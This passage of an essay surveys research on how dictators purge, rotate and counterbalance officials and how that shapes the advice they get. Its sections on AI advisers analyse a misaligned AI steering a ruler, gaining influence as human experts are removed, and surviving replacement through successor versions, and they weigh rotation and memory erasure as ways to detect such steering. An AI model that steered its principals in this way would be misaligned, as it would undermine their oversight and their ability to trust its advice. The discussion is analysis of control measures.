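It is less certain that purges keep rulers in office. Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état*, tested whether leaders who survive a coup attempt last longer if they purge, and longer still if they purge harshly. Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, cite that work as initial evidence that purges lengthen tenures. However, rulers who are able to purge harshly may already have been safe. Baturo and Olar found that autocrats survive longer when they move officials between posts but not when they dismiss them, though they accept that a ruler facing a real threat may sometimes do better to dismiss or purge.

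### Who goes and who stays

Bokobza and her colleagues followed more than 23,000 cabinet members in 115 autocracies between 1967 and 2016, recording who left from one year to the next. In years after a failed coup, rulers replaced an extra 8 to 11 percent of the cabinet compared with other years. In a cabinet of 25, that means two or three more ministers than usual, so most of the cabinet stays.

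After failed coups, rulers mostly removed ministers who had the means to act against them. Defence and foreign ministers, vice presidents and deputy prime ministers were at higher risk, especially if they were new to the post or came from outside the ruler's party. A loyal, long-serving minister with a minor portfolio was no more likely to lose his job after a failed coup than in any other year.

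Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of The Morning After*, reran the analysis with other software and other statistical models and got largely the same results. The effect of failed coups lost statistical significance when they added measures of coup-proofing to the model with the most control variables. They also replaced actual coup attempts with each country's estimated risk of one. Higher risk was associated with more turnover when they compared years within a country, which fits poorly with Sudduth's theory, but the association lost significance when they compared years under the same leader.

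Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, found that dictators purged founding members of their regimes more often than later arrivals. They studied the careers of 572 people from 16 regimes between 1922 and 2020, all of whom had sat on their regime's most powerful body, such as the Soviet Politburo, Chile's junta or Iraq's Revolutionary Command Council. Rulers purged 31.7 percent of the members who had been there when the regime began, and 10.5 percent of those who joined later.

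Goldring and Matthews attribute this to the sources of the founders' power. Founders bargain for their offices while the ruler still needs them. They fill new ministries with their own supporters, and they know one another well enough to plot together. Later appointees owe their positions to the ruler and inherit staff that other people chose.

Rulers also treat purged founders and latecomers differently. Half of the purged founders went to prison, compared with 18 percent of the purged latecomers, and rulers executed two of the 46 founders but 20 of the 45 latecomers. Imprisoning a founder cuts him off from his followers without making him a martyr. The sample is small and not random, and 160 of its 572 names come from the Soviet Politburo, but the difference between founders and latecomers held when Goldring and Matthews left out each regime in turn.

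They also found that, after accounting for other characteristics, how long someone had served on the ruling body made no difference to his chance of being purged, although older members were somewhat safer. This differs from the cabinet study, perhaps because a regime's inner committee contains more dangerous people than its cabinet does.

Access to soldiers does not always increase the risk of being purged either. Goldring and Matthews (2023) studied 289 members of 32 ruling bodies whose leaders had seized power in coups that replaced the whole regime. These leaders purged civilians more often than members from the army or security services, whom they needed for protection against foreign enemies and popular revolts. A soldier's risk was higher if he had been a main plotter in the coup, because he had already shown he was willing to overthrow a leader.

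These studies suggest that rulers weigh a person's ability and willingness to seize power against what they would lose by removing him. None of the datasets records how much the ruler believed what a person told him, and Sudduth's figures also leave out everyone without access to armed force. The studies therefore don't show directly that an unarmed, long-trusted adviser who shapes the ruler's opinions tends to survive, but it is a reasonable inference. The closest match in the data is the veteran minister with a minor portfolio, who kept his post after failed coups.

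Recent removals in China show that a leader's trust does little to protect the men who command his soldiers. After the Communist Party congress of 2022, the Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces, had seven members, including its chairman, Xi Jinping. In October 2025 China's defence ministry announced that the party had expelled nine generals, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission, and Miao Hua, who had directed political work in the armed forces. In January 2026 the ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Another member, a former defence minister, had already lost his seat, so only Xi and one general remained of the original seven.

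Zhang's father had served with Xi's father, and Xi had kept Zhang in office past the usual retirement age. The official reasons were breaches of discipline and law, but outsiders can't tell whether Xi suspected a plot, disliked Zhang's independence or objected to corruption. *Purging Militaries* gives Xi as an example of a ruler who justifies purges by pointing to officers' crimes but clearly intends to strengthen his own power.

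### Whether personalist rulers purge more than others

Personalist rulers have more freedom to purge, because no party or officer corps can hold them to a bargain. Kroeger (2018), in *Dominant Party Rule, Elections, and Cabinet Instability in African Autocracies*, argues that leaders of dominant parties can't reshuffle ministers often without breaking their promises to share power, and that personalist leaders face fewer such limits and reshuffle more extensively. But a reshuffle may only move a minister to another post. In one statistical model of Goldring and Matthews's 16 regimes, personalist rulers appeared to purge less than others. Goldring and Matthews advise against making much of this result, and only three of the regimes were purely personalist.

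The question is harder to settle because the usual measure of personalism is partly based on purges. Geddes, Wright and Frantz count the arrest or killing of officers as one of the signs of personal rule. Once a ruler has done this, they normally give him the same score until he falls, so Stalin counts as purging the army in every year of his rule. Any correlation between that score and the number of purges therefore arises partly because both count purges.

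Sudduth's results could fit with personalist rulers purging either more or less than other dictators. The more often a ruler had already purged, the more likely he was to purge again, which would mean that personalist rulers purge the most. But a ruler who has finished removing his rivals has fewer people left to fear, and so less reason to purge.

### What purges do to the information a ruler gets

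A purge deprives a ruler of the skills of the people it removes. Early in 1978 Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), announced that he had uncovered a plot in the army. He had thirteen people executed and dismissed more than two hundred officers, many of them from regions he distrusted. In May, rebels crossed the southern border and captured the mining town of Kolwezi, and French and Belgian paratroopers had to retake it for him. The dismissals can't fully explain the army's failure, because it had needed Moroccan help against the same rebels a year earlier.

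The effect on advice takes longer to appear. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) extend their work on viziers into a theory of "degenerate autocracy", in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. By repression they mean killing defeated opponents rather than purging advisers, but the two are connected through the kind of adviser a frightened ruler wants.

Each round of their model runs as follows:

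1. The ruler appoints an adviser of competence *θ*, which now runs from 0.5 (no better than a coin toss) to 1 (always right).
2. The ruler is vulnerable with probability *q*. The adviser receives a signal about this, which is correct with probability *θ*.
3. The adviser also learns what reward, *R*, he could expect from the challenger if the ruler fell. The ruler doesn't know *R*.
4. The adviser reports that the ruler is in danger or that he is safe.
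5. The ruler chooses a safe policy, which is expensive, or a risky one, which costs nothing. He falls only if he is vulnerable and has chosen the risky policy.
6. The winner decides whether to kill the loser.

Betrayal in this model is a false reassurance. An adviser who sees danger reports it honestly as long as

*R* ≤ *w* + ((1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*)/(*qθ*))(*w* + *π*),

where *w* is his wage and *π* the punishment for lying to a ruler who survives. As in the vizier model, a less competent adviser is more loyal.

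To illustrate the ruler's options with invented numbers, suppose *q* is 0.5, the wage is 10 and the punishment is 90. Suppose also that the possible rewards average 20 and follow an exponential distribution, so small rewards are common and large ones are rare.

| Competence of the adviser | Largest reward he refuses | Ruler falls because the adviser lied | Ruler falls because the adviser was wrong | Ruler pays for the safe policy |
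|---|---|---|---|---|
| *θ* = 1 | 10 | 30.3% | 0% | 19.7% |
| *θ* = 0.9 | 21.1 | 15.7% | 5% | 32.6% |
| *θ* = 0.8 | 35 | 7.0% | 10% | 41.3% |

When the ruler moves from an adviser with *θ* = 0.9 to one with *θ* = 0.8, betrayals fall by more than half and honest mistakes double. He is safer overall, but he takes precautions more often, including many he doesn't need. He prefers the weaker adviser if losing power would harm him more than about 2.35 times as much as the safe policy would.

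Repression makes losing power more dangerous for a ruler. If he kills a defeated opponent, he faces fewer challenges for a time, but he also gains a reputation for killing. Anyone who later overthrows him has reason to kill him, since he would probably do the same if he regained power. With his life at stake, he appoints less able and more loyal advisers, and because his reputation can't get any worse, he has no reason to stop killing opponents. Losing power is less dangerous where losers survive. Egorov and Sonin note that 17 of Mexico's 54 leaders in the nineteenth century held the office more than once.

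A ruler who executes members of his own circle probably raises the stakes in the same way, though this extends the model. The families and followers of the dead would have their own reasons not to let him retire in peace.

The dictator then also makes these errors on questions where nobody is trying to betray him. Egorov and Sonin's main example is Vladimir Putin's decision to launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which they think did not result from any adviser's treachery. They write that Putin relied more and more on old personal connections instead of professional officials, and gave high posts to low-ranking security officers and as many as seven of his former bodyguards. They also write that before the invasion he publicly and privately ignored military and foreign-policy experts who did not fully support the war.

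Russia illustrates the theory but does not test it. Egorov and Sonin call the evidence about Putin's decision anecdotal and say they are not offering a theory of war. They also mention that the United States, with an elected government, badly underestimated the costs of the war it started in Iraq in 2003. A simpler alternative explanation is that a ruler who has removed every check on his decisions will sooner or later make a terrible one, however good his advisers are. Egorov and Sonin regard this explanation as complementary to their own.

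In the model, a harsher punishment, *π*, makes the adviser more honest, whereas in most accounts of dictatorship frightened officials lie. The difference arises because a ruler who survives in the model finds out what the adviser really saw and punishes him only if he lied. Real rulers can seldom do this, and many punish bad news.

The formula can take this into account. If an adviser expects to lose an amount *m* whenever he reports danger, his reward for honesty falls from *w* to *w* − *m*, which replaces *w* in both places in the formula. With the numbers above and *θ* = 0.9, a penalty of 10 lowers the largest reward he refuses from the challenger from 21.1 to 10. With a penalty of 20, the limit falls below zero, so fear alone leads him to tell the ruler that all is well, even if the challenger offers him nothing.

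The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China quickly, is the best-known case. Local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took grain from the villages based on these figures. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter criticising the exaggeration. Mao circulated the letter, denounced Peng, removed him, and then began a campaign against officials who shared his views. Honest reporting became more dangerous just as the famine grew worse, and tens of millions of people died.

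Three days before the invasion of Ukraine, Putin asked the members of his Security Council one by one, on Russian television, whether Russia should recognise two breakaway regions in eastern Ukraine. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, first suggested giving the West a last chance to negotiate. Putin told him to speak plainly, and Naryshkin became so flustered that he endorsed annexing the regions, which Putin had not proposed. We can't know what Naryshkin had told Putin in private, but on television he was clearly trying to work out which answer Putin wanted.

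### Removing an AI adviser

An AI adviser has none of the things that make rulers purge people, such as a defence portfolio, command of troops, followers in the ministries or old comrades on the ruling committee. In Sudduth's model, the ruler's gain from a purge is *V*(*p₂* − *p₁*). For an adviser that could not carry out a coup now or later, both probabilities are zero and so is the gain. The ruler would then keep the adviser if removing it had any drawback, however small. This would change if the ruler came to believe that the system could help plotters, for example because it also ran the army's communications.

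The same model implies that a ruler has one advantage over an AI adviser. He can drop it at any time, without waiting until it is weak, because no garrison will mutiny on its behalf. He also doesn't have to choose between prison, exile and execution, because it has no followers to be cut off from and can't become a martyr. A suspicious ruler who concludes that the system is steering him can therefore remove it more safely than Tiberius could remove Sejanus. Harari's critics could fairly argue that an AI is easier to dismiss than any human adviser.

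An AI system is harder in practice to purge than a minister. Its replacement may be a newer version of the same system, or another company's product built on the same underlying model, and if the first system had aims of its own, the replacement might share them. The ruler would also have to remove the system from every office that prepares papers for him, because it could still influence him through summaries that aides write with its help and submit under their own names. He can't check any of this himself, so he has to trust technicians, some of whom may owe their positions to the system.

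More thorough purges also raise *k*, the cost of doing without the AI adviser. Once a ruler has spent years removing able officials, the AI is the only source he has left that reads everything and answers at once.

The ruler might instead purge the people around the system. The official who introduced it, the head of the office that runs it and the engineers who maintain it all have careers and friends, so the usual triggers for a purge apply to them. If the official who introduced the system is purged, the ruler may well discard it too, because he thinks a traitor brought it in. But he may also keep it and put new people in charge, having lost the few who understood how it worked and where it tended to go wrong.

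Purges of other officials would probably give an AI adviser more influence. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an adviser prevails when he is informed and the ruler is not. A ruler becomes informed largely by talking to people who know the subject. If a purge reduces the share of questions on which he is informed from 50 to 30 percent, while the AI stays informed on 90 percent, the share of decisions in which the AI prevails rises from 45 to 63 percent. The ministers for defence and diplomacy are the most at risk after a failed coup, and they are also the best placed to contradict the AI about a war.

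Fear can also bias an AI adviser's advice. The system does not fear prison, but the people who choose it, adjust its instructions and decide which of its reports to pass on do. If the ruler punishes bad news, they have a motive to give him a system that avoids reporting it, and he will see that system agree with his frightened officials.

The size of the effect is uncertain. After a failed coup, rulers replace only a few more ministers than usual, so a single purge may leave plenty of people who can contradict an AI adviser. New ministers sometimes try to prove their worth by finding fault with whatever their predecessors relied on, but they also start out knowing little about the job. A new defence minister has to learn what the last one knew, and he could learn it from the AI system that briefed his predecessor, which would still be running.

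## Rotating officials between posts

A dismissed official may fight back. Kroeger gives the example of South Sudan, where President Salva Kiir sacked his whole cabinet in July 2013 during a power struggle with Riek Machar, and a civil war between their supporters followed. A ruler who fears this can move an official to another post instead. Unlike a purged official, a rotated one stays in the ruling group or can expect to return to it.

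Moving an official to a new post separates him from the subordinates who owe him their jobs, and building another following takes time. It makes his career depend on the ruler, who decides where he goes next. Rotation also limits how long he controls what the ruler hears about a subject, since his successor takes over the files and may discover what he left out. Breaking up followings mainly protects a ruler from coups, but changing the person who briefs him could also protect him from capture.

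Baturo and Olar (2026), in *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, describe how Mobutu began rotating officials after bloody purges in his first years. He appointed eight regional commissioners in January 1967, replaced five of them in August, and from then on moved commissioners at least once a year. He reshuffled his cabinet about sixty times. Ministers knew they wouldn't keep a post for long but could return however corrupt or inefficient they had been. Nguza Karl-i-Bond, his foreign minister, was sentenced to death in 1977 and was foreign minister again in 1979, which shows that it may take years to tell whether an official has been purged or rotated.

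Alexander Lukashenko has used a gentler version in Belarus. Between 1994 and 2020 he had eight heads of the security police, and only one retired. Two of the other seven became secretary of the Security Council, one became defence minister, two became ambassadors and two went on to run state companies. His subordinates failed to foresee the mass protests of 2020, and even then he moved those responsible to other state jobs.

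### Haile Selassie's appointments

Haile Selassie governed Ethiopia by constantly moving officials between posts. Josef Woldense's *The Ruler's Game of Musical Chairs* (2018) covers these moves from the emperor's return from exile in 1941 to his overthrow in 1974. Officials changed posts about every three years, too often for most of them to form cliques or rival centres of power.

Haile Selassie left the most powerful official of the early years in place. Wolde Giyorgis Wolde Yohannes was minister of the pen from 1941 to 1955, and he wrote down the emperor's orders and sent them out. Almost everything in the government needed the emperor's word, so this job gave him great influence over what other ministers could do. In 1955 Haile Selassie made him governor of a province, which ended his influence permanently without an arrest. Rotation can therefore end an adviser's hold over a ruler, though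 in this case the emperor used it only after fourteen years.

Rotation was less effective against the coup attempt of December 1960. One of its leaders, Germame Neway, had been governor of a southern district, where he gave land to tenants. After landowners complained, the emperor transferred him to a remote post near the Somali border. The transfer separated him from his southern supporters, but it gave him a grievance and left his brother Mengistu in command of the Imperial Bodyguard. The brothers seized the capital while the emperor was in Brazil, and the army defeated them within days.

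The soldiers who deposed Haile Selassie in 1974 were mostly junior officers and enlisted men. A ruler can rotate only the people whose appointments he handles himself, and these soldiers were too junior for Haile Selassie to handle theirs.

### How a minister's risk changes with time in office

If rulers remove ministers because they fear them, a minister's risk of dismissal should rise as he gains contacts and experience. Francois, Rainer and Trebbi tested this in *The Dictator's Inner Circle* (2014), using the names and posts of every government member listed in annual reference books for 15 African countries between 1960 and 2004. In most of these countries, a minister's yearly risk of dismissal rose by about half between his first and fifth year under the same leader. In some, it later fell.

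The leaders' own risk, by contrast, fell from about 17 percent in their first year to roughly half that after ten years.

In the model that Francois and colleagues use to explain the pattern, a minister gains some capacity to organise a coup in each year he serves. Call these random yearly gains *c₁*, *c₂* and so on. After *n* years he is able to attempt a coup if

*c₁* + *c₂* + … + *c_n* ≥ 1.

They estimate that the average yearly gain was 0.36 in Cameroon and 0.61 in Mobutu's Congo. On these figures, the chance that a minister has become dangerous after three years is 47 percent in Cameroon and 77 percent in Congo.

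He must also want to attempt it. Let *p* be the chance that his coup would succeed, *L* the value to him of being ruler and *M* the value of remaining a minister. He stays loyal if

*pL* ≤ *M*.

A minister's post becomes more valuable to him as he gains experience. If he staged a coup, he would give up that post to lead a new regime, which would be most fragile in its first years. Under some leaders, ministers reach a "safe date", after which even a minister who could attempt a coup would rather keep his job. The ruler dismisses ministers who become dangerous before that date and keeps the ones who reach it.

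The model also explains why rulers dismiss ministers before they have evidence of a plot. A minister who expects to want a coup in two years knows that the ruler will dismiss him before then, so he would do better to strike earlier. The ruler can work this out too, and dismisses the minister as soon as the minister is able to stage a coup.

Francois and colleagues reject the simpler explanation that leaders try out ministers and dismiss the bad ones, because a minister's risk of dismissal would then be highest at the start. They add that 33.4 percent of the ministers in a new leader's first cabinet had served in government before, which would be odd if their earlier dismissal had shown them to be incompetent. This second argument is weaker, since a new leader may not know or care why his predecessor dismissed someone. The data don't record what leaders or ministers were thinking, so the fear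 of coups remains an inference from the timing of dismissals.

If the model is right, long-serving ministers become safe from dismissal because they no longer want the ruler's job. They also know the most about their policy areas and about the ruler. A minister who has passed his safe date is therefore well placed to steer the ruler, who has stopped looking for reasons to remove him.

### Whether rotation protects the ruler

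Personalist rulers are known for constant reshuffles, and Kroeger examined whether they deserve the reputation. He recorded the cabinets of 94 authoritarian leaders in 37 African countries from 1976 to 2010 and counted how many ministers left each year and how many changed portfolios. His statistical model gives these predictions for departures:

| Type of ruler | Ministers who leave in a year without an election | Ministers who leave in an election year |
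|---|---|---|
| Personalist | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Leader of a dominant party | 3.2 | 7.0 |

Party leaders wait until after elections to make most of their ministerial changes, because colleagues expect some turnover then and are less likely to see it as a broken promise. Personalist rulers change ministers at more arbitrary times. The count also includes ministers who died or resigned, so it somewhat overstates dismissals under both kinds of ruler.

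Personalist rulers lost or removed more ministers than the other rulers did, but moved them between portfolios about as often. Leaders dismissed fewer ministers and moved more of them when the ethnic groups holding senior posts made up a larger share of the population. This fits the idea that rulers rotate people who would be risky to expel.

New leaders can't always change their cabinets freely. *For things to remain the same, how many things have to change?* (Corda, 2023) compares cabinets in 37 African countries after changes of leader between 2000 and 2022. Leaders who took over peacefully, without an election, from a colleague in the same party made changes equal to 53 percent of the cabinet in their first five months. The figure after coups and other violent takeovers was 107 percent, which is possible because one post can change hands more than once. Leaders who inherit office from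 a party colleague have neither an election victory nor an armed takeover behind them, so they need the old ministers until they are stronger.

Scholars disagree about whether rotation keeps a ruler in power. Baturo and Olar, who studied 402 autocrats between 1967 and 2020, conclude that it does. In their model, a ruler's yearly risk of losing office is about 12 percent if he reshuffles none of his cabinet and 4 percent if he reshuffles all of it. Dismissals raise the risk, from 6.5 percent if he dismisses none of the cabinet to about 23.5 percent if he dismisses all of it. The median ruler reshuffles about one in seven senior officials each year and dismisses about as many, so the difference in risk between two ordinary rulers would be much smaller.

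Another analysis, which covers all authoritarian regimes between 1968 and 2010, concludes that regimes and leaders generally last longer when they rotate their elites less. Much of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of "rotation". This analysis counts any change in who belongs to the ruling coalition, including the exclusion of old members, which Baturo and Olar count as dismissal. A ruler who keeps the same thirty people and moves them every year would score low on this measure and high on Baturo and Olar's. Both results may therefore be right, and rulers may tend to last when they keep the same people and move them between posts.

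The favourable result calls for caution for two reasons. First, Baturo and Olar count a minister who leaves and later returns as reshuffled, and rulers who last longer have more time to bring people back. Long-lasting rulers could therefore appear to reshuffle more than they do, though the main findings held when every exit was counted as a dismissal. Second, rulers may keep people on because they are already secure. Several measures of a leader's strength failed to explain who reshuffled, which is evidence against this, but rulers don't choose their methods at random, and statistical controls can't fully correct for that.

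Even if rotation keeps a ruler in office, he may base most of his decisions on the advice of a private secretary who is never rotated.

### What rotation costs, and who gains by it

An official who changes posts loses much of what he learned in the last one. The economist Gordon Tullock, whom Baturo and Olar quote, observed that a dictator may move people out of jobs they are suited for "simply because it is safer for him". Huber and Martinez Gallardo (2008) argue that in parliamentary democracies, even a competent minister achieves little if he leaves before he has had time to affect his department. *There's No Gratitude (In Dictatorships)*, which uses data on more than 2,800 finance ministers, finds that economic growth helps them keep their posts in democracies but not in autocracies.

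Baturo and Olar found that more dismissals were associated with lower income per person, but reshuffles had no clear effect on it. One possible reason is that permanent staff do much of a minister's work and stay in their posts when ministers move.

When officials rotate, the staff who stay behind gain influence. Under China's Qing dynasty (1644–1912), a county magistrate couldn't serve in his home province and usually moved on within about three years, to keep him from forming local ties. According to T'ung-tsu Ch'ü's *Local Government in China under the Ch'ing* (1962), the magistrate arrived as a stranger and depended on his clerks, local men who knew the tax records and precedents and could hide or alter a document before he saw it. The law limited clerks to five years, but many stayed on by changing their names. Centuries earlier, the scholar Ye Shi had complained that clerks held the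 kind of hereditary fiefs that officials had lost.

The career of Sergei Naryshkin, the Russian intelligence chief whom Putin embarrassed on television in 2022, suggests how far rotation can go at the top. Before he took over foreign intelligence in 2016, he had worked in the presidential administration, served as a minister and as deputy prime minister, run the president's staff and presided over the lower house of parliament. Baturo and Olar count six moves, each to a very different institution. Despite this wide experience of government, he would have depended on career officers to tell him what intelligence the service held.

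### Rotating an AI adviser

The research on rotation is about people, so applying it to an AI adviser requires inference. An AI system that stays in use while ministers come and go would be in much the same position as the Qing clerks. It would have a record of why the last three ministers chose a policy, what each promised and which objections the ruler dismissed.

How much this matters depends on how often the ruler rotates officials. Suppose a minister can judge 20 percent of the questions in his field in his first year, and 20 points more each year, up to 80 percent in his fourth. Suppose also that the AI is informed on 90 percent of them, and that the minister is the ruler's only check on it.

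| Time between moves | Questions the minister can judge, on average | Questions on which only the AI is informed |
|---|---|---|
| Four years | 50% | 45% |
| Two years | 30% | 63% |
| One year | 20% | 72% |

The numbers are invented, but other numbers would show an effect in the same direction as long as ministers learn on the job. A ruler who rotates ministers faster to protect himself from them leaves more of his decisions to the AI.

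A dictator could also rotate his AI advisers, but this would help only if the replacement differed enough from the old one. A new minister has different friends, ambitions and blind spots from the last, but a new AI version from the same developer, trained by similar methods on much of the same material, may keep the old one's aims. In that case, the switch would not protect him. If the new version also reads notes that the old one left, it picks up any slant in them.

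A system from another supplier is more likely to differ, although AI systems from different developers can share errors. The ruler would also still depend on a supplier, and might escape an American company's influence only by accepting a Chinese one's. Only a few suppliers can offer the most capable systems, so he would soon have to return to ones he had already used. Like Mobutu's ministers, suppliers hoping to return would have good reason to please him.

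A ruler could also keep the same AI adviser and erase its memory. Much of a misaligned adviser's skill at predicting when he would notice its steering (*θ* in the adapted vizier model) would come from dealing with him and learning, for example, which claims he checks, whom he distrusts and when he is too tired to argue. Without that experience, it would risk steering him only for larger gains.

But the same memory makes the system useful. If its memory of last year's negotiations is erased, someone has to brief it, and whoever does so gains influence. The ruler might erase only the record of his own conversations and leave the state's files alone. That would preserve more of the system's usefulness, though a capable system could still learn a good deal about him from his speeches and his notes in the margins of old papers.

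Rotation may work better for detecting steering than for preventing it. Many banks make employees in sensitive jobs take two weeks' leave, because a fraud that needs daily attention often comes to light when somebody else does the work. Unlike a new minister, who can't repeat his predecessor's meetings, a new AI system can answer the same questions as the old one from the same papers. The ruler's staff could then examine any differences between the answers. They would need to keep the old questions and papers where the outgoing system couldn't alter them. They would also need to know the subject well enough to judge which answer was better, and frequent rotation between posts makes people with that knowledge scarce.

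A ruler may replace an AI adviser because a better one appears or because he quarrels with its supplier. But an adviser that can't stage a coup doesn't arouse the fear that leads him to purge or rotate officials, so he would probably keep rotating his ministers and leave the AI in place.

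## Rival intelligence services and competing reports

A ruler can keep an adviser and still employ someone else to contradict that adviser. Many dictators keep several intelligence services with overlapping duties, often alongside a second army. Political scientists call it counterbalancing when these forces watch and check one another.

Rival intelligence services can stop any one of them from organising a coup, and they can let a ruler compare what different people tell him. Only the comparison protects him from capture by an AI adviser. Services designed to prevent coups may be bad at supporting it, because restricting contact between services hinders analysts as well as plotters.

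### Rival services as a guard against coups

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) describes the expensive measures that the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria used to protect themselves from coups. They filled key posts from a trusted family, tribe or sect, built a second army alongside the regular one, and set up several security agencies that watched the army and one another. They also trained regular officers well, partly because a skilled officer understands how many units a coup would need, and the police are more likely to hear of a plot as he recruits more people.

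Overlapping agencies create what Quinlivan calls a market with "multiple sellers" of security and one demanding buyer. A service that keeps quiet about a plot risks a rival reporting it first. This works only if each service can contact the ruler directly. Hafez al-Asad of Syria usually telephoned his subordinates himself, but three or four security chiefs were allowed to call him.

In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, the ruling Baath Party's only security chief, almost overthrew Iraq's rulers despite poor organisation and little political support. They learned the danger of relying on a single security chief, and the number of agencies grew afterwards. In Syria, Asad fell ill in late 1983 and came to suspect that his brother Rifaat, who commanded four brigades in Damascus, meant to succeed him. Asad brought other special units into the capital, and Rifaat backed down after a stand-off of about a month.

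Quinlivan's three governments all survived, so they can't show whether rival forces were the reason. The political scientist Erica De Bruin makes this criticism of earlier research in *6+1 Questions* (2021). Her own data cover the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, including countries whose rulers fell. In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), she found that coup attempts succeed less often when other armed forces counterbalance the army. Judging from sixteen attempts she studied closely, the main reason is that some soldiers resist. A presidential guard, for example, has cause to fight because it expects a new regime to disband it.

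However, counterbalancing does not reduce the number of coup attempts, and creating a new force makes an attempt in the following year more likely. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, De Bruin found in her 2020 book that new intelligence services and popular militias raised the risk of an attempt, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no clear effect. She accepts that the cause may run the other way, since rulers who expect a coup have the most reason to create a new force. She also found that coup attempts turn into civil wars more often when there is an armed counterweight.

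Others are more doubtful. Gutmann, who reviewed De Bruin's book for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, wanted to see whether her result on coup success holds under other measures of counterbalancing. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that sophisticated precautions give a ruler more time, but that the risk of a coup stays high however long he rules.

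Even on the favourable reading, a new intelligence service set up to check the old one's reports may be one of the more dangerous kinds of counterweight. De Bruin's data also cover only coups, so they can't show whether rival services keep a ruler from being misled.

### What fragmented services find out

Greitens argues in *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016) that autocrats face a "coercive dilemma". To guard against a coup, a ruler needs several competing services recruited from a narrow social group, but to guard against a popular revolt, he needs one coordinated service with recruits and informers throughout society. He can't have both, so he has to choose which danger to take more seriously.

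Competing services recruited from a narrow group learn less, because they have few contacts among the people they watch and little reason to share what they hear. Because they can't tell who is dangerous, they use more violence and aim it less carefully. Greitens told the Weatherhead East Asian Institute that violence fell in Taiwan during the 1950s, when the government was unifying its services, and rose in the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos, who kept his divided.

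The Arab Reform Initiative's *Coup-proofing Strategies in Turkey and Egypt* describes how rulers divide their services by limiting information sharing, forbidding joint operations and blocking communication between agencies. Each measure makes a coup harder to plan. It also makes it harder for an analyst in one service to discover that another has contrary evidence, and only the ruler and his private office see both services' files.

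Feaver, Brooks and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26*, describe limits to Greitens's evidence. Risa Brooks points out that Hosni Mubarak prevented a coup in Egypt for three decades through a bargain with the army, without dividing his security services, and that some communist governments in Eastern Europe prevented coups with centralised services. She also suspects that the theory is partly circular, because a ruler who has found another way to prevent coups will seem unworried about them, and that lack of worry would then be used to explain his unified service. Joseph Wright adds that nearly all the dictatorships Greitens studied later became democracies peacefully, which is unusual.

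Her evidence also concerns what services know about the population. A service that is poor at finding dissidents in a village might still be good at reading foreign telegrams.

### When two interested advisers reveal the truth

The ruler may compare the reports himself. In *A model of expertise* (2001), the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan worked out when this helps. In their model, a decision-maker consults two experts who know the facts but want a different outcome than he does, and the second expert hears the first's advice before giving his own. Consulting both is always worthwhile if their biases run in opposite directions, and never if they run in the same direction.

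A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. The danger of an attack is between 0 and 1, and the ruler wants to mobilise to that level. A hawkish adviser wants 0.1 more than the danger justifies, and a dovish one wants 0.1 less. The real danger is 0.5. If the ruler believed whatever the hawk told him, the hawk would say 0.6.

The ruler now lets the dove reply. His rule is to follow the hawk's figure unless the dove names one that the dove would have no reason to prefer if the hawk's figure were correct.

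1. The hawk says 0.6. If that were true, the dove would want 0.5 and would welcome anything between 0.4 and 0.6, so the ruler ignores any reply in that range.
2. The dove says 0.4. If the danger really were 0.6, he would gain nothing from this, since 0.4 is as far from the 0.5 he would want as 0.6 is. The ruler therefore believes him and mobilises to 0.4.
3. The hawk, who wanted 0.6, would have done better to say 0.5. Had he done so, the ruler would have accepted only a reply of 0.3 or less, or one above 0.5. None of these suits the dove better than 0.5, so he would not have objected.

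If a second hawk replaces the dove, the method fails. He also wants 0.6, so he lets the exaggeration stand.

The method also fails when the real danger is close to zero, because the dove cannot offer a lower figure. Krishna and Morgan prove that two experts who speak once each never reveal everything. If they may also answer each other's objections, experts with opposite leanings can sometimes reveal the whole truth.

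*A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from different assumptions. Its experts have imperfect information and make proposals at the same time, and the decision-maker understands so little that he can tell only which proposal is higher. A second expert can then help even if he is at least as biased as the first, and two experts with equal biases are better than two with opposite ones. Many rulers are probably somewhere between the two models, understanding enough to discount a hawk's advice but not enough to work out what he must have known.

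In both models, an adviser's bias is his own, but in a dictatorship much of it comes from the ruler. If he punishes people who contradict him, every service leans towards what he already believes, regardless of its own interests. Even five agencies that hate one another can then share a bias, just as five hawks would.

### Saddam Hussein's services before 2003

Greitens classifies Saddam Hussein's Iraq as a fragmented system with no coordinating authority. General Security, military intelligence, the foreign intelligence service and the Special Security Organization all operated inside the country, and the Special Security Organization also watched the other three. The agencies guarded well against coups. They broke up a CIA-backed plot among Iraqi officers in June 1996, and no coup removed Saddam in his twenty-four years as president.

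The effect of Saddam Hussein's rival intelligence services on his judgement is clearer than for most dictators, because American forces captured his government's files and recordings in 2003 and questioned his officials. The Iraqi Perspectives Project, a study for the US military published in 2006 by the historian Kevin Woods and his colleagues, found that Saddam had expected France and Russia to prevent an invasion. He thought that if the Americans invaded anyway, their fear of casualties would stop them short of Baghdad. After his capture, he told the FBI interrogator George Piro that he had expected something like the four days of air strikes in December 1998.

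He could see the enemy's build-up in Kuwait on television, but he lacked an honest account of his own side. Officers told the project's interviewers that commanders overstated their units' readiness and weapons officials reported progress on stalled projects, because bad news brought punishment. A rival service could have exposed the false reports, but its chief would then have risked punishment for bringing bad news.

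Measures to prevent coups made this worse. Republican Guard commanders could not freely coordinate with the regular army units beside them, so officers had little chance of discovering how weak the whole army was. The lack of coordination was an old problem; Quinlivan cites a former Iraqi chief of staff who said that the Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

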